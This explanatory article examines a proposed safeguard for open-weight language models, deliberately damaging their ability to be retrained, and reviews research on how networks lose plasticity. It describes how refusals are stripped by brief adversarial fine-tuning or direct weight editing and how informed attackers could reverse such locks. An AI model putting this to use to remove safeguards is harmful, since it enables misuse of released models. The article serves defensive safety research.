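# Deliberately induced loss of plasticity as a safeguard against harmful fine-tuning

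## The proposal and the problem it addresses

Deliberately induced loss of plasticity is a proposed safeguard for AI models that developers release for anyone to download. Plasticity is a neural network's ability to learn a new task through further training. Networks that train for a long time often lose some of it by accident, and researchers usually treat the loss as a defect to repair. Under the proposal, a developer would deliberately damage this ability before release while leaving the model's present behavior alone, so that people could run the model as usual but would struggle to retrain it for harm. Research on networks that must keep learning has developed mostly separately from research on safeguards for downloadable models, so much of the connection between them is inferred.

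### Training, fine-tuning and open weights

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of adjustable numbers, its weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training improves the weights in small steps. At each step a program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs fall from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

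$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

In this gradient descent update, $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training is slow if the learning rate is too small, but if it is too large, each step overshoots and the loss grows.

Developers pretrain a language model on a huge body of text and then train it further to adapt it, as the Kempner Institute's *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* explains. Fine-tuning is part of this second stage. It uses the same procedure as pretraining but starts from weights that already work and needs much less data. Developers use it to teach a model to decline dangerous requests. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) attributes refusals to fine-tuning on model answers and to reinforcement learning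 from human feedback, in which people's judgments of the outputs steer the training. Because models learn to refuse through training, more training can reverse that behavior.

The developer of a closed model decides who may train it further. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines an open-weight model as a downloadable file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on, and that nobody can recall. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that people who run such a model on their own hardware can easily switch off the filters that screen its inputs and outputs, and that mistakes in a released model are permanent. When OpenAI found in 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, it went back to the earlier version, but it could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight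 model with more than three million downloads a month.

Removing the refusals takes little work. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on a very small set of harmful examples was enough, and even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakened safety. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues write that existing safety training has rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning. *Immunization against harmful fine tuning attacks*, a forum post accompanying a 2024 paper of the same name, gives the usual explanation that safety training deactivates harmful capabilities but leaves them in the weights. An attacker seeking help with chemistry therefore only has to remove the refusals, without teaching the model the subject.

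Many people remove the safeguards from open-weight models. In July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels advertised missing safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. For now, a careful developer can estimate the potential harm before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how, before releasing gpt-oss, the company fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and found that it still fell short of the closed model o3. Such a test can justify releasing a weak model, but it doesn't make a strong one safe to release.

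### Plasticity, forgetting and refusal

Researchers measure plasticity by training a network on a new task and comparing its performance with that of a fresh or unaltered network given the same training. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two ways a network can do worse. It may fail to reduce the loss on the new data, or it may fit those data but perform badly on examples it has not seen. Either failure could in principle help a defender, though this is an inference, since the paper does not discuss safeguards. An attacker who fine-tunes a model on a hundred harmful answers wants it to comply with thousands of other requests, so a model that had only memorized the hundred would be of little use.

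Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting. If a network that recognizes cats is then trained on pictures of trucks, it has forgotten if it now fails on cats, and it lacks plasticity if it never gets good at trucks. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) describes the tension between the two as the stability-plasticity dilemma, in which too much stability keeps a model from taking in new information and too much plasticity erases the old. A lock is any change before release that keeps a model's outputs but makes further training harder or more expensive. In this example, a lock would have to keep the network good at cats while preventing it from getting good at trucks.

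Plasticity is how much further training can change a model, which is separate from whether the model refuses dangerous requests now. A model can refuse every such request and still be easy to retrain, as is roughly the case with today's open-weight models. A model with no plasticity left might still explain nerve agents to anyone who asks. Removing plasticity therefore cannot make a model safe, and at best preserves whatever safety it had at release.

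The proposal relies on the fact that models with different weights can compute the same function but differ in how easily they learn by gradient descent. Suppose a toy model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and output $y = uvx$, and training is meant to raise the product $uv$ from 1 to 2 by reducing the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(uv-2)^2$. From $u = v = 1$, with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent brings the product to 1.98 in ten steps. From $u = 100$ and $v = 0.01$, the model starts with the same outputs, but the first step at the same learning rate sends the product to about 1,001. Someone who tried only that learning rate would conclude that the second model cannot learn, even though a rate of 0.0001 would bring the product to about 2 in a single step.

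Real locks are subtler than this, and accidental plasticity loss involves other changes, such as neurons that stop responding and weights that grow large. But the toy model shows why it matters so much who does the training.

### Who the lock is meant to stop

The developer acts once, before release. After that, the attacker has the weights and chooses the data, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps), the learning rate and the number of steps. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) also assumes the attacker can alter the architecture and the loss function, as anyone with the weights can. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, add that the attacker knows how the lock works. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a defense should hold even if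 everything about it is public except a secret such as a key. The two-weight trick above fails this test.

Locking a model cannot stop an attacker who can afford to pretrain a comparable one. It also cannot prevent distillation, which is training a second model to imitate the first, because distillation needs only the first model's outputs and a lock preserves those by design. Sakamoto and colleagues note that pretraining and distillation cost about the same order of magnitude, and they assume an attacker whose budget is far below either.

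That still leaves a wide range of possible attack budgets. In a forum exchange titled *What attack budget are you imagining defending against?*, one participant suggests that defenders worried about a state or a large terrorist group should plan for a budget of 1 to 10 percent of the cost of training from scratch. The participant sees no promising way to make fine-tuning hard for such a group, even by trying to block all fine-tuning. In reply, another participant concedes that the experiments under discussion used "baby" sized attacks. Nobody in the exchange measures the gap, but a few dozen training steps is a tiny fraction of one percent of a pretraining run.

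*Gradient Immunity* (2026) narrows the problem further by assuming that a small safety-critical part of the model stays protected, for instance by freezing or encryption. It also excludes attackers who delete, bypass or replace that part. Anyone with an ordinary weight file can unfreeze a frozen layer, so results under that assumption don't apply well to a determined attacker.

The most useful distinction, between a safety regime and a security regime, comes from *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). In the safety regime there is no adversary. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on its customer records and unintentionally weaken its refusals. Such a user follows standard recipes, so making those recipes less effective at changing the model may be protection enough. In the security regime, a motivated attacker reads the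 paper describing the safeguard and adapts. Rosati and colleagues claim success for their own method only in the safety regime, and they prove that an informed attacker can undo a broad class of such methods with modest resources. Casper and colleagues likewise say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any safeguard, and that the practical aim is to make removing it onerous.

A model's safeguards can also be removed without fine-tuning. Many of the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face were made by directly editing the weights to suppress refusal. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves model editing outside its framework, and a safeguard that only impairs learning would not prevent such edits.

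### What a lock must achieve

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets out four conditions for a successful defense. The first is resistance. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness $f$, such as the score from a toxicity classifier, and a highest acceptable value $\phi$. Strong resistance means that the defended model $M^*$ stays within the limit however long the attacker trains:

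$$f(M^*_t) \le \phi \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Weak resistance means only that the model takes many fine-tuning steps to cross the limit, ideally more than the attacker can pay for. It is the realistic goal because, according to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can overcome safeguards.

The second condition, stability, requires the defended model to do about as well on harmless tasks as the original and to be no easier to trick with clever prompts. The third, generalization, requires the defense to work against harmful data that the defender never saw. The fourth, trainability, requires that harmless fine-tuning still work in about the same number of steps as before. The paper treats this condition as optional because a model that learns nothing is still protected.

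If induced loss of plasticity impairs learning in general, it should easily pass the generalization test on this list, because an attacker couldn't avoid it by switching to different harmful data. It fails on trainability for the same reason, since it impairs harmless fine-tuning too. Sakamoto and colleagues openly accept this tradeoff for their own lock, which uses the model's architecture to make training more expensive for harmless users as well as attackers, whatever data they choose.

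The immunization paper warns that a defense that removes trainability would create social pressure to undo it for innocent reasons. Sakamoto and colleagues add that one person can unlock the model and share it with everyone else. Together, these points suggest that a lock on all fine-tuning would give thousands of legitimate developers a motive to produce an unlocked copy, which a malicious user could then download. The trade in uncensored models shows that someone will host such copies.

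Comparing locks requires numbers. Recovery time is the number of training steps an attacker needs to reach a chosen level of the blocked behavior, so it puts a figure on weak resistance:

$$t_{\text{rec}} = \min\{t : f(M^*_t) > \phi\}$$

The time needed to recover a removed capability depends heavily on how the attacker trains the model. In one test by Rosati and colleagues, a language model from which developers had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge relearned it in 120 training steps at a low learning rate and in 20 steps at a rate thirty times higher. A reported recovery time therefore means little unless it is the shortest the tester found across a wide range of settings.

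Steps are also an imperfect stand-in for cost. A lock might leave their number unchanged and make each one slower, or force the attacker into twenty failed runs before one works. Sakamoto and colleagues define adaptation cost to cover both cases. For a model $g$, a task $T$ and a target performance $p$, the cost $C_T(g \to p)$ is that of the cheapest strategy that reaches the target, in hours of computing on graphics processors, and any search for good settings counts toward the bill. The locking factor is then the cost for the locked model $g$ divided by the cost for the original $f$:

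$$\kappa = \frac{C_T(g \to p)}{C_T(f \to p)}$$

Sakamoto and colleagues credit a lock with a given factor only if the ratio is at least that large for every task and every target. The most efficient strategy may be one that nobody has thought of yet, so experiments can show that a factor is no higher than some value, but not that it is as high as claimed. Even a large factor may provide little protection. If removing a model's refusals takes 30 steps, a lock with a factor of 100 raises that to the equivalent of 3,000 steps, which a small company or a patient hobbyist could often manage.

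### Has anyone tried it?

Searches of preprint servers and the wider web in early December 2026, using several wordings, found no published defense described as deliberately inducing the pathologies of continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts defenses against harmful fine-tuning into immunization before release, safeguards during fine-tuning and repair afterwards, and names no family of defenses after plasticity. Only immunization is much use for open-weight models, because the developer is absent during and after fine-tuning.

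Researchers have deliberately induced loss of plasticity as a form of sabotage. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, rearranged a network's random starting weights so that negative contributions were concentrated in the same places and many neurons became inactive. The weights looked statistically normal, but accuracy on a standard set of handwritten digits stuck at 50 percent, whereas an unmodified network easily exceeds 98. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried to cause the same failure through the training data. After they added 200 synthetic images to 60,000, most of their networks reached only 86 to 88 percent accuracy in five passes through the data, compared with about 96 normally. Some networks recovered within that time, and each result comes from a single run. Kluss and Bunzel built "learning blockers",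 manipulated data that prevent a continual learner from learning a later task.

These attacks show that loss of plasticity can be induced deliberately, but under easier conditions than a safeguard would face. Grosse and colleagues tampered with networks that had not yet learned anything, so there were no skills to preserve, and the victims in all these scenarios do not know that anything is wrong. A developer would have to do comparable damage to a finished model without changing its outputs, and the damage would have to last even after the attacker had read how it was done.

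Closely related defenses exist under other names. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) concentrates pretraining in a sparse part of the network and keeps the location of that part secret, which makes fine-tuning unstable for anyone who doesn't know it. Rosati and colleagues increase the curvature of the loss, which forces training to take tiny steps. The newest of these papers, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), reports that its method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it, and that under the strongest attacks, models protected by two older defenses end up about as harmful as models protected by its own.

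## How networks lose plasticity by accident

Researchers have proposed several causes of accidental plasticity loss: units that stop responding, weights that grow large, shifts in the inputs to activation functions, features that become redundant, and changes in the curvature of the loss. They disagree about which matters most. A developer who wanted to remove a model's plasticity deliberately would need to choose carefully among these changes, because some destroy abilities the model already has while others leave its outputs unchanged.

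### Thousands of tasks in a row

The most thorough demonstration comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They randomly paired 1,000 classes of pictures from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, to create tasks such as telling cats from houses or stop signs from school buses. For each pair, they trained a small image-recognition network with 250 passes through 1,200 pictures, then tested it on 200 others. The network kept its weights between tasks, except those of the output layer, which were reset to zero. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy meant the network had become worse at learning.

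On early tasks the networks got up to 88 percent of the test pictures right. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear model, which has no hidden layers and cannot learn features. The group's preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), reports a fall from 89 to 77 percent. The learning rate affected when the decline began, but no rate tested prevented it.

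A second experiment used an 18-layer network with the standard aids to training. It learned to recognize five classes from CIFAR-100, another picture collection, then ten, and so on up to 100. Because the task gets harder as classes are added, the researchers compared the network at every stage with a fresh one trained on the same classes. Earlier training improved accuracy at first but reduced it after 40 classes, and with all 100 classes the network was 5 percent less accurate than the fresh one. Forgetting cannot explain this result, because the network kept training on the old classes too.

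The third experiment needed less computation, so the researchers could test more variations. For each of 800 tasks, they rearranged the pixels of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, applying the same new rearrangement to every image. The network saw each image once per task. Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. Small networks lost the most plasticity, but even networks with 10,000 units per layer lost some.

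Most of these losses are modest by a defender's standards. Guessing scores 50 percent on a two-class task, so a network at 77 percent was still learning a good deal from each new pair. Dohare and colleagues also note that plasticity loss may not appear when there are few tasks. The loss can be much worse in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about 3 million training steps, then deteriorated, and was failing every trial after 20 million.

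### Dormant units

Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum, its preactivation, through an activation function. Most of these experiments use ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) scores each unit by comparing its average activation with the average for its layer:

$$s_i^\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i^\ell(x)|}{\frac{1}{H^\ell}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k^\ell(x)|}$$

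Here $h_i^\ell(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $\ell$ on input $x$, and $H^\ell$ is the number of units in the layer. A unit counts as dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of zero, only units whose activation is zero on every input count as dormant.

Gradient descent cannot directly revive a silent ReLU unit. The gradient for each incoming weight is multiplied by the slope of the activation function, which is zero when the unit's summed input is negative. The gradient for each outgoing weight is multiplied by the unit's output, which is also zero. Neither set of weights changes unless changes in earlier layers push the sum above zero again. A network with many such units learns like a smaller network.

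The share of dormant units rises as plasticity falls. In the scrambled-digit experiment, up to 25 percent of units died over 800 tasks. But dormancy is an unreliable guide to plasticity. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) found that networks also lose plasticity with leaky ReLU, a variant that lets a fraction of each negative sum through so that the gradient never vanishes. Resetting dormant units doesn't always leave fewer of them, either. In *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), networks that received such resets ended with 62.3 percent of their units dormant, compared with 50.0 percent in networks that received none. According to *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025), a unit's activation in newer architectures often reveals little about how well it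 can still learn.

### Growing weights

The usual measure of weight growth is the average absolute value of all $N$ weights in the network:

$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|w_i|$$

This average rose throughout the scrambled-digit experiment. Large weights can make training unstable, because the gradient passing back through a layer is multiplied by that layer's weights. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler problem, in which the weights grow at different rates in different layers, so the same change in the weights affects the output much more in one layer than in another.

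In many modern networks, large weights slow learning down. These networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them to a standard size. *SingularClip* (2026) points out that parts of such a network are scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying their weights $\theta$ by any positive number $c$ leaves the output unchanged:

$$f(x;\theta) = f(x;c\theta)$$

Differentiating both sides shows that weights $c$ times as large receive gradients $c$ times as small, so the relative change in the weights at each step is $c^2$ times smaller. If the weights grow tenfold, a learning rate that used to change them by 1 percent per step now changes them by 0.01 percent.

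The best evidence that weight growth contributes to plasticity loss comes from experiments that prevent it. When Dohare and colleagues added a penalty for large weights, their ImageNet networks kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty may have had other effects, so this result does not prove that large weights alone caused the loss of plasticity.

### Shifts in the inputs to activation functions

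Engineers choose a network's random starting weights so that, across the training data, each layer's preactivations have a mean near zero and a variance near one. The bend in the ReLU then falls in the middle of the preactivations, so a typical unit is on for some inputs and off for others. Training can shift these distributions. A unit goes dormant if its mean drifts far below zero, and becomes linear if its mean drifts far above, because it then passes every input through unchanged. Lyle and colleagues call these linear units "zombies". They still receive gradients, but a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, so a network with too many zombies can represent fewer functions.

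To observe this, the researchers trained a small network to memorize random labels for images of digits, then reshuffled the labels and kept training. The network's confident predictions were now wrong, so the loss and gradients jumped. At first, training erased the old answers, and many updates raised or lowered a unit's preactivation for every training image at once. The number of dead units rose sharply. As the network began to fit the new labels, the updates became more varied and some units recovered.

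The optimizer can make this worse. Adam, one of the most widely used, sets each step $u_t$ by dividing a running average of the gradient, $\hat{m}_t$, by the square root of a running average of its square, $\hat{v}_t$:

$$u_t = \alpha\,\frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With the default settings, the average in the numerator adapts faster than the one in the denominator, so after a jump in the gradient, Adam divides a large number by one that is still small. A steady gradient gives steps of about size $\alpha$, but a large enough jump gives steps more than six times as large within ten updates. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, saw default Adam kill most of the ReLU units in a small network this way, on a task that a fresh network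 could solve perfectly.

### Redundant features

The outputs of a hidden layer are the features that later layers combine. If many units give nearly the same output, the layer has fewer distinct features than units. To count them, researchers record the layer's outputs on a sample of inputs as a matrix $\Phi$ and compute its singular values $\sigma_k$. The preprint by Dohare and colleagues turns these into an effective rank:

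$$\operatorname{erank}(\Phi) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2, because one direction accounts for 97% of their sum.

Effective rank fell along with accuracy in the scrambled-digit experiment. The researchers suggest that the network learns a simple solution with few distinct features for each task, then has to start the next task from it. Duplicate units are also hard for gradient descent to separate. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) prove that if units in a group have identical outputs and receive identical error signals, gradient descent keeps them identical whatever the data. To test this, they trained a network, widened it with copied units so that its activations stayed the same,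 and continued training. The wide network behaved like the original narrow one under both ordinary gradient descent and Adam.

The trap was easy to escape. In simple networks, a single training step with random noise about 1 percent as large as the gradient made the copies start to drift apart. Vision transformers, a more modern design, also escaped the trap after a small disturbance but stayed close to it.

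A layer can also score low because one feature is far larger than the rest. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to predict random numbers plus a large constant. The larger the constant, the more slowly the networks later learned new targets. One direction in their feature space had come to represent the constant, and it was far larger than the others. The first task never changed during training, so plasticity loss does not require a long series of tasks. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) also reports plasticity loss in models trained on a fixed data distribution.

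### Testing the simple explanations

Dormant units, large weights and redundant features often accompany plasticity loss, but they could be side effects of long training. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues reasoned that a real cause should correlate with plasticity in the same direction on every learning problem.

They trained 128 agents with DQN, a reinforcement-learning method in which a network predicts future reward. Each agent saw an image and chose one of ten actions. The researchers varied whether the images showed digits or everyday objects, and whether the reward depended on the true labels, on random labels or on reaching one rare state. They also varied the optimizer and the random starting point. Every 5,000 steps they copied the network and trained the copy for 2,000 steps to match a new random function, repeating this for ten functions. They defined plasticity as

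$$\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\big[\ell(\theta_t^*)\big]$$

where $\theta_t^*$ stands for the copy's weights after this extra training, $\ell(\theta_t^*)$ for the loss that remains, and $b$ for the loss of a trivial predictor.

One study compared plasticity with the size of the weights, the rank of the weight matrices, the rank of the features and the share of inactive units. Each measure correlated positively with plasticity in one learning problem and negatively in another, and most of the correlations were weak. For instance, large weights were associated with more plasticity loss in agents trained on images of everyday objects, but with slightly less in agents trained on images of digits. For feature rank and inactive units, the direction of the correlation depended on the reward.

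Lewandowski and colleagues found counterexamples in an even simpler setting. They repeatedly shuffled the labels of 1,280 digit images and varied only the activation function. With leaky ReLU, the network's updates grew larger while its learning got worse, so vanishing updates could not explain the decline. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the rank of the features fell but the network kept learning. They also rewarded a leaky ReLU network for keeping its features diverse, and both the rank and the error rose between the fifth and tenth tasks.

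These results show that none of the simple measures fully explains the loss of plasticity, but any of them could still contribute to it. For example, Lyle and colleagues trained several kinds of network for 15 million steps on labels that kept changing, and in every kind the weights grew as plasticity fell. Yet the networks with the largest final weights were not always the least plastic. A network whose units have all become inactive passes no gradients back, so its weights stop growing when it can no longer learn. Weight growth can therefore cause plasticity loss without consistently correlating with it, which weakens the 2023 argument against weight growth as a cause.

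### Changes in curvature

Lyle and colleagues proposed that the shape of the loss function, rather than the simple measures, explains the loss of plasticity. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature along one direction in the space of weights. To see whether training itself raises the curvature, the researchers started two copies of a network from the same weights. One took ordinary training steps while its task kept changing, and the other took steps of the same size in random directions. They then measured the curvature of each copy's loss on a new task. Curvature rose in both, but the largest eigenvalues grew much faster in the trained copy. When the researchers trained networks from later in training on new tasks, the loss fell more slowly and more erratically than in networks from earlier in training, but it did not get stuck at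 a high value.

Lewandowski and colleagues looked at the number of curved directions. They measured it at the start of each new task by counting how many of the Hessian's singular values, from the largest down, make up 99 percent of the total:

$$\operatorname{erank}(H) = \min\Big\{j : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{j}\sigma_i(H)}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i(H)} > 0.99\Big\}$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights. The Hessian's rank, which counts the curved directions, fell when networks lost plasticity and stayed roughly constant when they did not. This held on two benchmarks of digits, a benchmark of small photographs, and a sequence of 500 ImageNet pairs. The full Hessian is too large to compute for most networks, so the researchers estimated its rank from the gradients on individual examples. They checked the estimate in a small network and found it accurate for the first few tasks and somewhat less accurate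 for later ones. They say they do not know why training removes curved directions.

A network with few curved directions learns slowly because gradient descent makes little progress along flat ones. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, work this out for a simplified network whose output depends linearly on the weights being trained. The error splits into independent parts, one for each direction. After $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the part along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ has shrunk to this fraction of its original size:

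$$(1-\eta\lambda)^K$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, 100 steps of gradient descent halve the error along a direction with curvature 0.69 but remove less than 1 percent of it along a direction with curvature 0.0069. If most of the error on a new task lies along directions as flat as the second, the network cannot learn the task in the time available.

The formula connects high peak curvature to a shortage of curved directions. Training diverges along a direction if $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2, so the sharpest direction limits the learning rate for all the others. Raising the peak curvature tenfold therefore slows progress along a gentle direction about as much as making that direction ten times flatter.

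One small study casts some doubt on the importance of sharpness. Koster and Kukla (2024), in *Neural Network Plasticity and Loss Sharpness*, trained networks on sequences of digit tasks with two methods that steer training toward flatter regions of the loss surface, and neither reduced plasticity loss. But the networks trained without these methods had hardly any plasticity loss to reduce (their accuracy changed by less than 0.05 percentage points per task on average), so the experiment is weak evidence about severe cases.

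### Several causes at once

Lyle and colleagues (2024) conclude that plasticity loss has several independent causes and that blocking one does not stop the others. For example, penalizing large weights does not by itself keep preactivations in a useful range. Treating both problems together eliminated almost all plasticity loss in their artificial tasks. They also found a common problem in networks damaged in different ways. Some had learned targets with a large constant offset and others had memorized successive sets of random labels, but in all of them the gradients for different inputs had become entangled, so changing one prediction tended to change many others.

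Curvature may link these causes. Prakash and colleagues report that remedies designed for different causes all keep the Hessian from collapsing. *FIRE* (2026) proves a tighter bound on curvature for weight matrices that come closer to preserving lengths and angles, and it links the same property to fewer dormant units and a higher rank. Neither result shows that curvature is the root cause.

The experiments may also exaggerate the problem by changing tasks suddenly. In one test by Lyle and colleagues, replacing 1 percent of the labels at a time did little harm, but replacing 10 percent at a time sped up the decline considerably. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) studied this directly. The network memorized random labels for digit images perfectly at first, but after 50 abrupt changes of labels it did no better than chance. Blending each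 set of labels into the next in two large steps helped somewhat, and using 50 small steps kept accuracy nearly perfect throughout. Liu and Mou explain that a small change moves the best weights only slightly, so gradient descent can follow them, whereas a sudden change can leave the network stuck in a poor solution.

### Which causes could a developer reproduce?

None of these papers discusses safeguards, so we can only infer from their results which causes a developer could reproduce without changing a model's outputs.

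Training a model on thousands of scrambled tasks until it lost plasticity would not work as a safeguard, because it would overwrite the model's skills. The developer would then have to reteach those skills to a network that had become bad at learning.

Silencing units directly has a similar drawback, because it removes whatever they contribute to the outputs. A developer could silence only the units that contribute little, but the remaining units would learn as before, and they hold the knowledge an attacker wants to use.

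Copying units preserves a network's outputs exactly, as the widened networks of Joudaki and colleagues show. But the widened network can still learn, though no more than the narrow one could. To make a model learn like a tiny network, a developer would have to limit it to a tiny network's abilities. An attacker could also add a little noise, which would let the copies learn independently.

A developer can shift a unit's preactivations without changing what the network computes only in special cases. If the unit is on for some inputs and off for others, making it always on or always off changes its output. If it is always on, the developer can raise its output by a constant and cancel the change in the next layer, but such a unit was already behaving linearly. Adam's outdated averages cannot protect the model, because they are not part of its weights and an attacker can start with a fresh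 optimizer.

Scale is different. For any positive number $c$,

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\operatorname{ReLU}(z)$$

so a developer can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000, divide its outgoing weights by 1,000, and leave every output unchanged. The gradients for the incoming weights become 1,000 times smaller and those for the outgoing weights 1,000 times larger, so no single learning rate suits both. This is the two-weight example from the introduction on a larger scale. In a network with normalization layers, a developer could instead enlarge all the weights in a scale-invariant part.

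Large activations can also lower a layer's effective rank without removing any features. Suppose a developer adds a unit that outputs 1,000 on every input and gives it outgoing weights of zero. The model's outputs stay the same, but the new unit dominates the layer, so the layer's effective rank drops toward one. The gradients for the zero weights are very large, so the first training step at an ordinary learning rate would destabilize the model. Both tricks work by raising curvature, which Rosati and colleagues do deliberately in their defense against harmful fine-tuning.

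Reproducing accidental plasticity loss, even perfectly, might not stop the attacks that matter most. The experiments measure how well networks learn arbitrary new tasks, often after hundreds of earlier ones. But removing a model's refusals takes only a small change, and an attacker can introduce the new data gradually. Of the causes considered here, only scale imbalance can slow such a change without sacrificing capacity the model needs. However, rescaling leaves the model's abilities intact, so an attacker can reverse the imbalance without losing any of them.

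## Whether large language models lose plasticity

Recent experiments suggest that large language models lose plasticity, but slowly and by much less than a safeguard would need. Most of the evidence on accidental plasticity loss comes from small networks that classify images. Those results may not apply to large language models, which have a different design and usually train on a fixed mixture of text.

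### Learning Vietnamese after long training

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* describes the most direct test. Researchers at the company Zyphra trained eight GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that converts words into numbers. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, then on 5 billion tokens of each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then on new English text. The researchers repeated this cycle up to 48 times.

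After each cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and discarded it. They chose Vietnamese because it is unrelated to the other eight languages, which should therefore help little in learning it. During this training they kept measuring the loss on held-out Vietnamese text and computed the area under the loss curve (AUC), which is smaller if the model learns faster. The score after cycle $k$ is the percentage change since the first cycle:

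$$100 \times \left(\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_k}{\mathrm{AUC}_1} - 1\right)$$

A positive score means the model learned Vietnamese more slowly than it did after one cycle. The researchers reset the optimizer before every language, so any decline had to come from the weights.

At first, training on other languages helped the larger models, lowering the AUC of the 53-million-parameter model by 0.5 percent and that of the largest by more than 1.5 percent. But every model eventually began to get worse, the two smallest right after the first cycle and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The decline was small. In the three smallest models, the choice of the last language before the test could change the AUC by up to 2 percent, and the researchers say that such differences often hid the loss of plasticity.

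To find the onset more precisely, they ran extra tests after Chinese, German and Russian, which help about equally with Vietnamese, and smoothed the results. The onset came after 6 tasks in the smallest model and 118 in the largest, where a task is 5 billion tokens of one language. They then fitted a power law for the onset $T$, in tasks, as a function of the number of parameters $P$:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

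Under this law, a model twice as large can train on about 1.8 times as much data before it starts losing plasticity. A model with a billion parameters would start losing plasticity after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion parameters after about 9 trillion tokens.

These extrapolations are uncertain. The law was fitted to eight models, all less than a third the size of the billion-parameter model. It puts the onset for the 53-million-parameter model at about 32 tasks, but the observed onset was at 54. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so the data don't firmly rule out an exponent of 1, which would make the onset proportional to model size. A straight line fitted the eight points almost as well, although it was much worse at predicting a model left out of the fit.

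The researchers also trained the three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together, which is closer to how developers pretrain real models. All three still lost plasticity. The 27-million-parameter model became worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the start after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time. Sudden changes of task may therefore speed up the loss.

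The researchers found the same warning signs inside the models as in smaller networks, and the signs were just as unreliable. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 percent of the units became dormant. But in the 12-million-parameter model, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, while plasticity kept falling. The average size of the weights usually grew, but in the 106-million-parameter model it shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while the model got worse at learning.

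They also examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. A head gives the earlier tokens weights $p_i$ that add up to 1, and the entropy of these weights measures how evenly it spreads them:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

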